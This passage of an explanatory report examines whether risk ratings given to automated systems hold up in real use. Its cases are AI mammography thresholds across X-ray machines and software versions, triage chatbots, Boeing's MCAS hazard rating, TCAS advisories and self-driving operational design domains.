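Even a threshold that works as intended may not have been chosen for safety alone. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 review, lists studies that used the vendor's default threshold, studies that set one using outside data, and one that chose it in advance to exclude about half the examinations from human reading. In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, the AI flagged 11.2% of cases for an extra review during an extended pilot. The site couldn't handle that many, so it moved to a stricter threshold before going live,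 and the share fell to 7.4%. This can be sensible, since reviewers' workload should be part of the decision, but it means that a change in staffing can make a threshold out of date even if the patients and the software stay the same.

Some scans never get a risk tier because the AI does not read them. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a study at a Scottish health service, the AI did not read 10.4% of the examinations it received because they met its exclusion criteria. A coding error in an old computer system also kept the images of 4,992 women, 29.1% of the total, from reaching the AI. Cancer and recall rates were similar for the women affected and the rest, so the error did not seem to affect a riskier group. But a programme that had cut its radiologists' hours because it expected AI to read every scan would have had too few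 readers. Kelly and colleagues conclude that a service using AI as its second reader must still have a human second reader available.

### One threshold and three X-ray machines

The more dangerous error, in which the AI flags too few women, appeared in a Swiss study. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial system, ProFound AI, on 22,673 mammograms from the canton of St Gallen. Six sites took the scans in 2022 and 2023 on Siemens, Philips and GE machines. The software scored each scan from 0 to 100, and the researchers simulated a programme that recalled every woman whose score reached a threshold.

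They chose the threshold score that maximized the *Youden index*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. For all the scans together, that score was 23. They then repeated this for each machine separately.

| | Siemens | Philips | GE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans | 11,773 | 5,764 | 5,136 |
| Cancers | 74 | 35 | 21 |
| Median score | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Scans flagged at 23 | 23.5% | 5.0% | 22.7% |
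| Sensitivity at 23 | 90.5% | 65.7% | 90.5% |
| Best threshold for the machine | 37 | 16 | 30 |
| Scans flagged at that threshold | 12.9% | 8.4% | 17.2% |
| Sensitivity at that threshold | 87.8% | 77.1% | 90.5% |

At the same threshold, the AI caught 67 of 74 cancers on Siemens scans but only 23 of 35 on Philips scans. Philips scans had lower scores even after the researchers adjusted for age, breast density, family history and earlier surgery. This gap was hard to see in the overall sensitivity of 83.8%.

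Separate thresholds helped the Siemens sites most. Raising the threshold there to 37 cut the share of flagged scans almost in half, but left two more cancers unflagged. Across all three machines, the flagged share fell from 18.6% to 12.7%. That is still about twice the 6.3% of scans that the Swiss radiologists discussed at consensus meetings without AI, so it's unclear whether the programme would save any work.

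On the Philips scans, a threshold of 16 caught four more cancers and still missed eight of the 35. Blum and colleagues suspect that the software had seen too few Philips images in training. An executive at iCAD, which makes it, told them that most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. If that is the reason, the AI is putting individual scans in the wrong order, which is wrong placement, and no threshold can fully correct it. Radiologists had no special difficulty with the Philips images. Reading in pairs without AI, they caught 94.3% of the cancers on them and 83.8% on the Siemens ones. (These figures flatter the radiologists, because most of the cancers in the data are there because a radiologist found them, but that applies to every machine.)

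The 77.1% sensitivity on Philips machines is weaker evidence against the AI than it looks, though. With 35 cancers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 90%. The Youden index also weights sensitivity and specificity equally, which few doctors would accept for cancer, and a lower threshold might have caught more cancers but raised more false alarms. When Blum and colleagues averaged sensitivity and specificity, Philips was only slightly behind, at 84.6% against 87.7% for Siemens and 86.8% for GE. However, they chose the thresholds and tested them on the same scans, which tends to make all the machine-specific results look better than they would on new scans.

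The evidence that the same score means different things on different machines is much stronger, because it comes from thousands of scans. iCAD had licensed the software for all three machines, and at first neither the programme nor its radiologists knew about the difference. A score of 18 is above the best threshold for Philips but less than half the best threshold for Siemens, so a radiologist who reads scans from several sites might reasonably dismiss it. Blum and colleagues recommend checking each machine separately and, if necessary, not using the AI on some of them. They also note that separate thresholds are awkward to run and that a programme could instead buy the same machine for every site.

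### New software and earlier surgery

A software update can change the tiers immediately. The Danish programme moved from version 1.7 of Transpara to version 2.1, and *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes close to showing how that affected its tiers. Larsen, Lee and colleagues ran both versions on 117,709 Norwegian examinations from 2009 to 2018, each of which two radiologists had read without AI. The data included 737 cancers found at screening and 200 interval cancers.

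The next table uses their counts to show what one-reader tiers like the Danish and Swedish ones would have contained.

| | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Scores 1 to 7 (Danish cut-off)** | | |
| Share of all scans | 68.1% | 68.4% |
| Cancers found at screening | 32 | 10 |
| Interval cancers | 61 | 67 |
| **Scores 1 to 9 (Swedish cut-off)** | | |
| Share of all scans | 89.8% | 89.3% |
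| Cancers found at screening | 95 | 48 |
| Interval cancers | 110 | 111 |

With either cut-off, the update would have left the workload almost unchanged and moved many cancers out of the one-reader tier. The share of screen-detected cancers with the top score of 10 rose from 87.1% to 93.5%. The update did little for interval cancers, which two radiologists had failed to detect.

Although the totals improved, some cancers' scores moved in the wrong direction. While 58 screen-detected cancers rose to a score of 10, another 11 fell below it. Both radiologists had found three of those 11 at least moderately suspicious. Under the Swedish rule, those 11 women would have lost their second reader because of the update. A programme can find such cases before it switches by running the new version on old scans, as Larsen and colleagues did. However, all their images came from one model of Siemens machine,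 so the Danish programme would need to repeat the test on its own images.

Tiers can also mean different things for different patients, even with the same machine and software. Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, studied 24,427 patients screened at Johns Hopkins, a US hospital group, after it began using Transpara. About a fifth had had breast surgery or carried a small metal or gel marker from an earlier biopsy. Scars and markers can look like cancer on a mammogram.

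When the researchers counted both the intermediate and elevated tiers, the AI still caught about 90% of cancers in patients who had had surgery or had only a marker, much the same as in everyone else. But it raised false alarms more than twice as often in these patients. Among patients without cancer, it put 5.9% of those who had had surgery and 6.2% of those with only a marker in the elevated tier, compared with 2.7% of ordinary patients. In its guide, the supplier tells users to expect 167 cancers per 1,000 elevated examinations. Radiologists at Johns Hopkins found 136 per 1,000 among ordinary patients and about 49 per 1,000 in each of the other groups.

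This error is fairly harmless in a programme that uses tiers to assign readers, because it gives some women more attention than they need. It matters more if a radiologist treats the label as a probability and orders a biopsy because of it. The reassuring result on sensitivity is less certain than the result on false alarms, since the two groups had only 41 cancers in total.

### What the device's own risk class covers

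None of these problems would automatically change a device's regulatory class. The FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same in use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a briefing for US lawmakers. The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI devices since 1995. Most are in Class II (moderate risk), and most reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale.

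A recall, in which a manufacturer corrects or withdraws a device, is one public sign that a problem got through this review. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records in November 2024. They found 182 recalls involving 60 devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls. Of the 182 recalls, 43.4% came within a year of the device's clearance, about twice the rate that earlier research had reported for 510(k) devices in general. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7).

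A later analysis is less clear about validation. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices until August 2024 and found that 43 had been recalled, after a median of 458 days. Devices with missing information about clinical studies were recalled at 1.39 times the rate of devices with published studies, but the interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no difference. The two teams studied largely the same devices but modelled them differently, and the link between limited clinical evidence and recalls is best treated as likely but not settled.

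Neither study measures how often patients end up in the wrong tier. Manufacturers recall a product when somebody has traced a fault to it. Researchers found the low scores on Philips scans because they looked for them, and a hospital with only Philips machines would have had nothing to compare them with. In those conditions, a device can go years without a recall.

The regulator's judgement also applies only to a particular use. iCAD intends radiologists to use ProFound AI while reading scans themselves. Letting the software decide alone would be a different and riskier use, and Blum and colleagues write that it would not be ethically or legally permissible in practice. Their simulation tested this use, so its results should not be used to judge the product as sold. Ren and colleagues found that devices with reports of incorrect use had 3.33 times the recall rate of others, though this interval,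 from 0.97 to 10.71, also just includes no effect.

Since 2022, US law has let manufacturers submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the modifications they expect to make to a device and how they will assess each one. A manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as the device remains safe and effective. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI devices in August 2025. A manufacturer could use its plan to commit to a test like that of Larsen and colleagues before every update.

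The plan covers changes to the device, but most of the changes in London were to its surroundings. A hospital that buys new X-ray machines has not modified the AI. A plan could in principle let the supplier adjust the threshold at each site, but someone there would still have to notice that it needed adjusting. Congress has asked the FDA to report on whether it needs new powers to monitor how AI devices perform after deployment.

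### Chatbots that tell patients how urgently to seek care

Chatbots also sort patients into tiers when they advise someone to stay at home, see a doctor or go to hospital. They have had less regulatory scrutiny than mammography software. As of June 2026 the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device that uses generative AI, according to the Congressional Research Service.

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health guidance to the public. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it on 60 written cases. They made 16 versions of each, varying the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether family or friends had played down the symptoms. The chatbot had to choose one of four tiers: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go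 to an emergency department now. Three physicians had decided the correct tiers using clinical guidelines.

When only one tier was correct, the chatbot did well in the middle of the scale and badly at the ends. It was right for 93.0% of the answers that should have been "within weeks" but for only 35.2% of those that should have been "stay at home". In 33 of its 64 answers about emergencies (51.6%), it recommended waiting 24 to 48 hours. The share of borderline cases that changed tier rose from 3.3% to 13.3% when relatives or friends downplayed the symptoms.

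The 51.6% figure is based on only two medical situations, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, each presented with and without test results. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, the chatbot made no such errors in 128 answers. It seems to have recognised classic emergencies but had trouble with patients who were still fairly stable but likely to get worse.

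In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) suspected that the test itself had caused some of the failures. Ramaswamy and colleagues had required the chatbot to answer with a letter from A to D, rely only on the information in the message and ask no questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the 60 basic cases to six other AI models in several formats. With the original instructions, the models rated the emergency cases as less urgent than they were in 17% of answers. This rose to 50% when the cases were written in a patient's own style and the models could answer freely. It was 21% when the cases were in that style but the models had to answer with a letter.

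Part of the explanation is that the four tiers don't include same-day care. Every free answer that counted as too low told the patient to get care the same day, which falls between "within 24 to 48 hours" and "now". Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also served as judges and had to assign such advice to one tier or the other. Many free answers also told patients to check something, such as a symptom or a reading, and go to hospital if it was bad, but a test with a single message can't follow up on the result.

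The answer format could also have the opposite effect. In a separate experiment on an asthma case, three models each recommended emergency care in all 25 of their free-text answers. When the question was multiple choice, they chose the emergency option 4, 6 and 0 times out of 25.

This doesn't clear ChatGPT Health, which Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test because OpenAI did not offer it in their region. Advice to see someone later the same day could also be too slow for a person whose breathing is failing. Their work does show that a figure like 51.6% is specific to the model, cases and answer format tested, and should not be read as the rate at which chatbots in general miss emergencies.

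Newer models still make these mistakes. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a blinded comparison from November 2026, ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that was not urgent enough in 8% of high-risk respiratory cases, compared with 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1. Each figure comes from only 50 answers. All of these tests used written questions, so none of them measures how patients fare once a chatbot is in use. Ramaswamy and colleagues note that real patients tend to leave out symptoms and misapply good advice.

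A clinic might take a chatbot that has done well in free conversation and add a form that makes it choose an urgency level for every patient. This change in answer format could move some patients to a different tier even though the model is the same, and the clinic would have to test the chatbot and the form together to find out.

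## Do hazard ratings given to aircraft automation hold in service?

US manufacturers sort aircraft failures into five severity classes, which determine how rare each failure must be and how many backups the design needs. The table gives the current limits, from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

| Class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
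| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to be reliable, or a few serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

For a fleet that flies a million hours a year, these limits allow ten major failures of a given kind every year, one hazardous failure every ten years and one catastrophic failure every thousand years.

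The rules also forbid any single failure from causing a catastrophic outcome, however unlikely that failure is. Designers must assume that any one part could fail on any flight, so they need a second sensor, computer or hydraulic system that won't fail for the same reason. If a backup could be broken without anyone noticing during one hour in 1,000, the main part may fail only about once in a million hours, because the two figures multiply to one in a billion. For a major failure, a manufacturer can sometimes do without redundancy if it shows that the failure is rare enough.

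Several of these definitions depend on how well the crew copes, so to rate a failure, a manufacturer has to predict how the pilots will respond to it.

### How Boeing rated MCAS

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, a horizontal surface at the tail. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months after MCAS activated when it shouldn't have, killing 346 people. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains how Boeing had rated this failure. (The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, is the US accident investigator.)

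MCAS worked only while a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the air, and a high reading from either one was enough to activate MCAS. Pilots could stop or reverse the stabiliser's movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later. Each command moved it by a fixed amount, regardless of its current position. The FAA (2020) found that repeated commands could therefore tilt the aircraft too far for the pilots to correct with the control column alone.

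Boeing gave a rating of "major" to a failure in which MCAS activated wrongly in normal flight and moved the stabiliser as far as it could. To reach this rating, Boeing assumed that pilots would easily notice the movement and counter it immediately, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that if the movement continued, they would follow the standard procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes flipping two cutout switches to disconnect the electric motor. Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA guidance.

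To check the rating, Boeing put pilots in a simulator and moved the stabiliser as fast and for as long as MCAS would. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning and the nose dropping, and could feel the column getting heavier. But Boeing did not simulate a fault that would trigger MCAS. In a real aircraft, a faulty angle-of-attack sensor would also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Both the simulator tests and the safety report that the NTSB reviewed left out these warnings.

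In March 2016 Boeing decided to change MCAS to improve the aircraft's handling near a stall at lower speeds. Pilots assessed the revised function in a motion simulator, and Boeing kept its "major" hazard rating. Boeing was right to re-evaluate the function after changing it, but the re-evaluation could not reveal a problem that the tests left out.

Boeing's idea of an immediate response also had little evidence behind it. FAA guidance for test flights, where the pilot knows which malfunction is coming, allows about one second to recognise it and one to three seconds to react. Airline pilots on ordinary flights don't expect a malfunction. *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), by GAMA, a trade association of aircraft manufacturers, summarises the findings of an international panel of regulators. The panel found that manufacturers seemed to be designing aircraft on the assumption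 that any pilot would respond correctly within four seconds. It found no studies that supported the FAA guidance. In several FAA studies, pilots of small private aircraft took many seconds, and sometimes minutes, to recognise and respond to malfunctions. Airline pilots in a NASA study were also much slower than the guidance allows, even when they expected the event.

### What three crews did

The first crew known to have faced the failure was flying for Lion Air in Indonesia. The left sensor read about 20 degrees too high, and the captain's stick shaker vibrated for the whole flight. The crew countered several nose-down movements before they realised that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain set the trim switches to cutout, switched them back, and set them to cutout again when the problem returned. The crew went through three checklists and completed the flight with manual trim.

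A different crew flew the same aircraft next, on 29 October 2018. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew brought it back up each time with the switches on the control wheel, but they did not fully counter the last few movements. All 189 people on board died.

On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew only partly countered the first time MCAS pushed the nose down. After the second, they discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data suggest they used them. By then the aircraft was out of trim, and they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About half a minute before impact, the electric trim briefly responded again, so someone had probably turned the switches back on. MCAS then pushed the nose down once more, and all 157 people on board died.

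The NTSB concluded that none of the three crews had responded as Boeing had assumed. Even the crew that landed safely did not go straight to the right procedure. The NTSB also cited earlier research showing that several competing alerts can narrow people's attention and delay their response. The simulator tests had covered whether pilots could handle a moving stabiliser, but not whether they could recognise it as the most urgent of several problems.

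### The forecast inside the rating

A calculation shows how much depended on the pilots. Let *f* be the failure rate and *u* the share of failures that end in a crash because the crew doesn't cope. The crash rate is then *f* × *u*. If the failure is as frequent as the "major" class allows, *f* is 1 in 100,000 flight hours, so *u* must be no more than 1 in 10,000 to keep crashes to one per billion flight hours.

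By the rule of three, Boeing would have needed about 30,000 simulator trials without a crash to show this, each with a different crew who didn't know what was coming. Three flights are too few to estimate *u*, and investigators studied them because two had crashed. Still, two crashes would fit a rate of 1 in 10,000 only if about 20,000 crews had faced the same fault.

Current FAA guidance says it is not feasible to quantify the probability of crew errors. If specialists judge that pilots will recognise a failure and that responding won't overload them, the manufacturer may treat the response as successful, which in effect sets *u* to zero.

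The distinction between major and catastrophic failures was reasonable, but Boeing rated a failure that could kill everyone on board as only "major." If Boeing had rated it catastrophic, it could not have let one faulty sensor activate MCAS. Because pilots were expected to handle the failure, the "major" rating required less protection against it, which left the aircraft more dependent on them.

Following the rules more closely might not have helped. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) notes that both Boeing and the FAA had suggested the certification complied with regulations. The committee's majority staff took this as evidence that the regulations were flawed.

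### What regulators changed

The FAA's first response also relied on pilots. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, it ordered airlines to give crews a more detailed version of the runaway-stabiliser procedure, including an instruction to leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight. In December 2018 it estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on one. The Columbian reports that a later expert panel called for a substantial overhaul of how the FAA makes such assessments.

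After the second crash, the FAA grounded the aircraft until November 2020. Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high. It also limited how far MCAS can move the stabiliser, so that pilots can always control the aircraft with the column. The FAA required that safety after any foreseeable stabiliser failure no longer depend on how quickly the crew carried out a procedure. When its review found another very rare failure that needed a prompt response from the crew, Boeing added a monitor that shuts down the faulty commands automatically. This approach is more robust than predicting pilots' reaction times more accurately, because the aircraft stays controllable even if the prediction is wrong.

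Unbiased measurements of reaction times are also hard to get. The Senate Commerce Committee found that, during the work to return the aircraft to service, Boeing inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

Changes to the general rules have been slower. A US law passed in 2020 will stop the FAA from certifying a new airliner unless the manufacturer's assumptions about pilots' response times are realistic and based on test data or other technical validation. But the ban takes effect only after the FAA issues regulations following an expert review. In May 2023, GAMA wrote that there was still no guidance on how to validate assumptions about crews in a hazard assessment.

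The FAA's 2024 guidance partly addresses this problem. Under it, manufacturers should check that pilots will recognise a failure and can reasonably be expected to respond in time. They should also consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all, and modify the system or the crew's tasks if necessary. These checks would probably have raised difficult questions about MCAS, but the guidance is voluntary and still relies on specialists' judgement.

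The NTSB made seven recommendations in 2019. It wanted manufacturers to reassess the 737 MAX and all other US-certified airliners, taking every possible alert into account, and the FAA to notify foreign regulators. It also wanted validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots, cockpit tools that show which problem to deal with first, and rules requiring manufacturers to use both. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the regulation that accompanies the new guidance, lists four NTSB recommendations that it addresses, none of which is among these seven.

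Another proposal would use evidence from service to correct the ratings. The FAA (2022) describes a committee's recommendation that airlines be told the assumptions behind a safety assessment and that their experience be used to update it. The first Lion Air crew reported the airspeed and altitude alerts to an engineer after landing. An airline that knew Boeing expected pilots to recognise a runaway stabiliser immediately could have seen that flight as evidence against the rating.

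### When pilots must obey the machine

In one well-known case, aviation authorities gave a machine's instruction priority over a person's. Airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft by their radio transponders. If another aircraft gets dangerously close, TCAS issues a *resolution advisory*, such as an instruction to climb or descend. When both aircraft have TCAS, the units coordinate so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends.

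On 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were converging at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS instructed them to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided. Fortune (2015) reports 71 deaths.

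Earlier rules had not been clear enough about which instruction took priority. International rules now require pilots to follow the advisory even if a controller tells them to do the opposite, with narrow exceptions, such as when following it would endanger the aircraft.

Many pilots still don't respond correctly to advisories. Drozdowski and Michalski, in *What's Going On Up There?*, describe a study by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, that used radar data from nine million flight hours. Eight seconds after the first advisory, pilots were following only 38% of them correctly. According to FlightGlobal, they had not followed nearly 24%, and in 33% of cases they were moving in the opposite direction. Results were markedly better after 12 seconds, but pilots were still flying almost a third of the advisories incorrectly. They never correctly followed more than 30% of instructions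 to start a climb or descent, however long the advisory lasted.

Pilots report following advisories more often than radar data suggest. In a survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries, summarised in *TCAS RA Not Followed*, 15% of advisories were not followed and 6% were flown in the opposite direction. The most common reason for not following an advisory was that the pilot could see the other aircraft. Part of the gap probably comes from how compliance is measured, since a pilot climbing too slowly after eight seconds may count as non-compliant on radar but remember having obeyed. IATA, the airlines' trade association, describes a more lenient method that gives credit to pilots who are still changing their vertical speed. Pilots may also forget their mistakes or not notice them.

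The radar study did not examine why pilots failed to comply, and Eurocontrol says it was not well placed to determine whether safety had suffered. The study also found about 50 aircraft a day flying with the advisories switched off for longer than the rules allow, according to *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*.

These figures cast doubt on the assumption that pilots will obey the advisories, but they don't show that the priority rule is wrong. If anything, they are a reason to automate the response. 50SkyShades reports that Airbus equipped its A380 and A350 to fly the advisories automatically, partly because it worried that pilots would react too slowly or incorrectly.

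### Why a collision warning is easier to classify

TCAS needs only another aircraft's position and closing speed, and it selects from a few vertical manoeuvres. MCAS also had a simple trigger, but a high reading could mean either a near stall or a broken sensor. These situations require opposite actions, and MCAS could not distinguish them using one sensor.

The controller whom TCAS overrules is also at a disadvantage, working from radar that updates every few seconds and possibly unaware of the advisory. With more time, a controller might find a better solution that accounts for other traffic, but there is no time to discuss it in the last seconds before a collision.

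Coordination matters even more, because a person's error rate (*h* in the earlier formula) rises when they depart from a plan that someone else is relying on. At Überlingen, the Russian jet's descent would have been reasonable if the other aircraft had stayed level. It was fatal because the other crew was following an instruction that assumed the Russian jet would climb. A needless advisory usually does little harm by comparison, because the aircraft briefly leaves its assigned height and then returns.

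Finally, the outcome of a TCAS instruction is easy to check. Radar and flight recorders show what TCAS instructed and what the pilots did in the seconds that followed, and IATA recommends that airlines routinely use flight data to follow up these events. By contrast, breast screening programmes may have to wait two years to learn whether a low-risk label was wrong.

Even pilots who follow every TCAS resolution advisory have no protection from the system where it issues none. It does not issue them very close to the ground, where an instruction to descend could cause a crash and false alarms would be common. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided at about 300 feet near an airport in Washington, killing 67 people (Homendy, 2026, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*). The NTSB has since recommended that aircraft now required to carry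 TCAS have its successor, ACAS X, instead.

### Sorting machine learning by authority

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts machine-learning systems by how much authority they have. At level 1, the AI assists a person, who makes the decisions. At level 2, the person and the AI work as a team, and the AI can take some decisions and actions under supervision. At level 3, the AI acts largely on its own. In November 2025 EASA proposed its first detailed requirements for trustworthy AI in aviation, which cover only levels 1 and 2. The FAA's 2024 AI roadmap instead emphasises the distinction between systems that finish learning before they enter service and those that continue to learn in use.

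A regulator needs both an authority level and a hazard class, because they measure different things. A level 1 system can still contribute to a catastrophe if the pilot follows bad advice from it. The formal level may also be a poor guide to who decides in practice. In most airliners, pilots carry out TCAS instructions by hand, while an A380 can carry out the same instructions itself.

An AI that suggests which airport to divert to after an engine fails would probably count as level 1, because the pilot chooses. But a busy crew might accept almost every suggestion, including the bad ones. If the manufacturer rated a bad suggestion as "minor" because pilots would notice it, the manufacturer would need to test whether they do, using ordinary airline crews who were also dealing with the failed engine and its alerts.

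## Can a self-driving system keep to the conditions it was designed for?

Carmakers rely on drivers, or on the car's own sensors, to notice during the drive when the car is about to leave its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions the system was designed for, much as Boeing relied on pilots to recognise a failure. The developer also has to set the limits of that domain correctly.

### How developers write an ODD

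Most developers take the term from SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation. It defines the ODD much as the BSI glossary does and leaves the developer to fill in the content. The international standard ISO 34503 supplies common headings: scenery (such as road types and junctions), environmental conditions (such as weather and light) and dynamic elements (such as other traffic and the car's own speed).

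A robotaxi company might restrict its cars to city streets in a mapped area, on roads with speed limits up to 45 mph, day or night, in rain up to 5 mm an hour, with no snow or standing water. Some of these limits are easier to keep to than others. The company can use a map to plan routes that never include faster roads, and it can check the rain using forecasts and sensors. Standing water may not be on any map or forecast, so the car has to recognise it on arrival.

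ISO 34503 also uses the term *ODD border*. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes this as one or more attributes that together define the limit of the ODD. For example, a car might handle heavy rain or a 65 mph road but not both at once. At the border, the system has to either hand over to a person who is ready to drive or start a manoeuvre that reduces the risk. SAE J3016 is looser about sudden changes. If the weather turns or something obscures the lane lines, a system can run briefly outside its ODD without this necessarily counting as an exit.

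### Who has to notice the edge

The answer depends on the level of automation.

| Level | What the system does | Who must notice the edge | What should happen there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Steers and controls speed under constant supervision | The driver | The driver takes over, possibly without a warning |
| 3 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | The system | The system asks the driver to take over |
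| 4 | Does all the driving in certain conditions, with no driver needed | The system | The car brings itself to a safe stop |

Level 2 asks the most of people. The UK Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a review of 59 academic studies, found that drivers had a limited understanding of where these systems stop working. They often overestimated how well a system would cope with bad conditions and complicated traffic, which are the things an ODD usually excludes. (Drivers can also be wrong about which mode is active, which is a separate problem.)

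Supervising also seems to make people slower to react without their noticing. Downes (2025), in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, describes a Macquarie University simulator study in which people covered about six kilometres with and without automation. With it, they rated their awareness of the situation higher but travelled further before reacting to both foreseeable hazards, such as a car with its indicator on, and surprises, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign.

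### Driver assistance on the wrong roads

Drivers can turn on some Level 2 systems in places where the manufacturer doesn't intend them to be used. Tesla designed Autosteer, the steering part of its Autopilot system, for motorway-type roads without cross traffic, but drivers could turn it on elsewhere. In 2016 a Tesla on a Florida highway with junctions hit a truck crossing its path, and the Tesla's driver died. Downes reports that Autopilot had been active for 37 minutes, during which the driver's hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds. After investigating, the NTSB recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

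Tesla instead relied mainly on warnings. In December 2023 it recalled about 2 million vehicles, nearly all it had sold in the United States, because Autosteer's controls might not do enough to prevent misuse. A software update still let drivers switch Autosteer on outside its intended roads, but it made the alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers used the feature off motorways, and suspended it for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

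The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, closed its investigation in April 2024 after finding at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse seemed to have played a part. It immediately opened another inquiry into whether the recall had worked, partly because crashes had continued after the update. Drivers also had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

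Two later investigations concern Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system, which also requires supervision. NHTSA opened the first in October 2024, after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust, to examine whether the system can detect when poor visibility puts it at the edge of its ODD. It opened the second in October 2025 because cars were breaking traffic laws, for example by running red lights, which can happen in perfect weather on a suitable road. Such investigations tend to move slowly, and the one behind the 2023 recall began in August 2021. None of the ten newest cases in NHTSA's records, opened between 23 October and 19 November 2026, is about Tesla.

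A manufacturer that knows where the car is could stop the system from switching on when the car is on roads it wasn't designed for. This would be a much stronger protection than an alert for limits that a map can show, but it wouldn't help with others, such as fog.

### How long drivers take to respond

At Level 3, the car has to detect when it is reaching the limits of the conditions it was designed for and alert the driver to take over, so safety depends on how quickly the driver can respond. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but averages for individual test conditions ranged from under one second to almost 20. People responded faster when the situation was urgent and more slowly when they were holding a phone or tablet.

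The average takeover time also doesn't show how slow some drivers are. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a motorway simulator to take back control when there was no emergency. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. The median was about 4.6 seconds for people who had only been watching the road and 6.1 for people who had been reading.

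At 30 metres per second, a car travels about 80 metres in 2.7 seconds and about 770 metres in 25.7 seconds. Drivers in the simulator had no reason to hurry, so the slowest could probably have taken over sooner if necessary. But a quick takeover can still be a bad one, because a driver who grabs the wheel within a second may not yet know what is wrong.

United Nations Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to take over before the car starts to stop by itself. Some of Eriksson and Stanton's drivers would have missed that deadline. The car therefore needs a fallback that works without the driver, and it has to detect at least ten seconds ahead that it is about to leave the conditions it was designed for. This is easy when the motorway is ending, because the end is on the map, but much harder when the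 car is approaching a patch of fog. Ben Morrison, one of the Macquarie researchers, points out that pilots may have several minutes to diagnose a problem and take over, whereas drivers have seconds.

### When the car has to stop by itself

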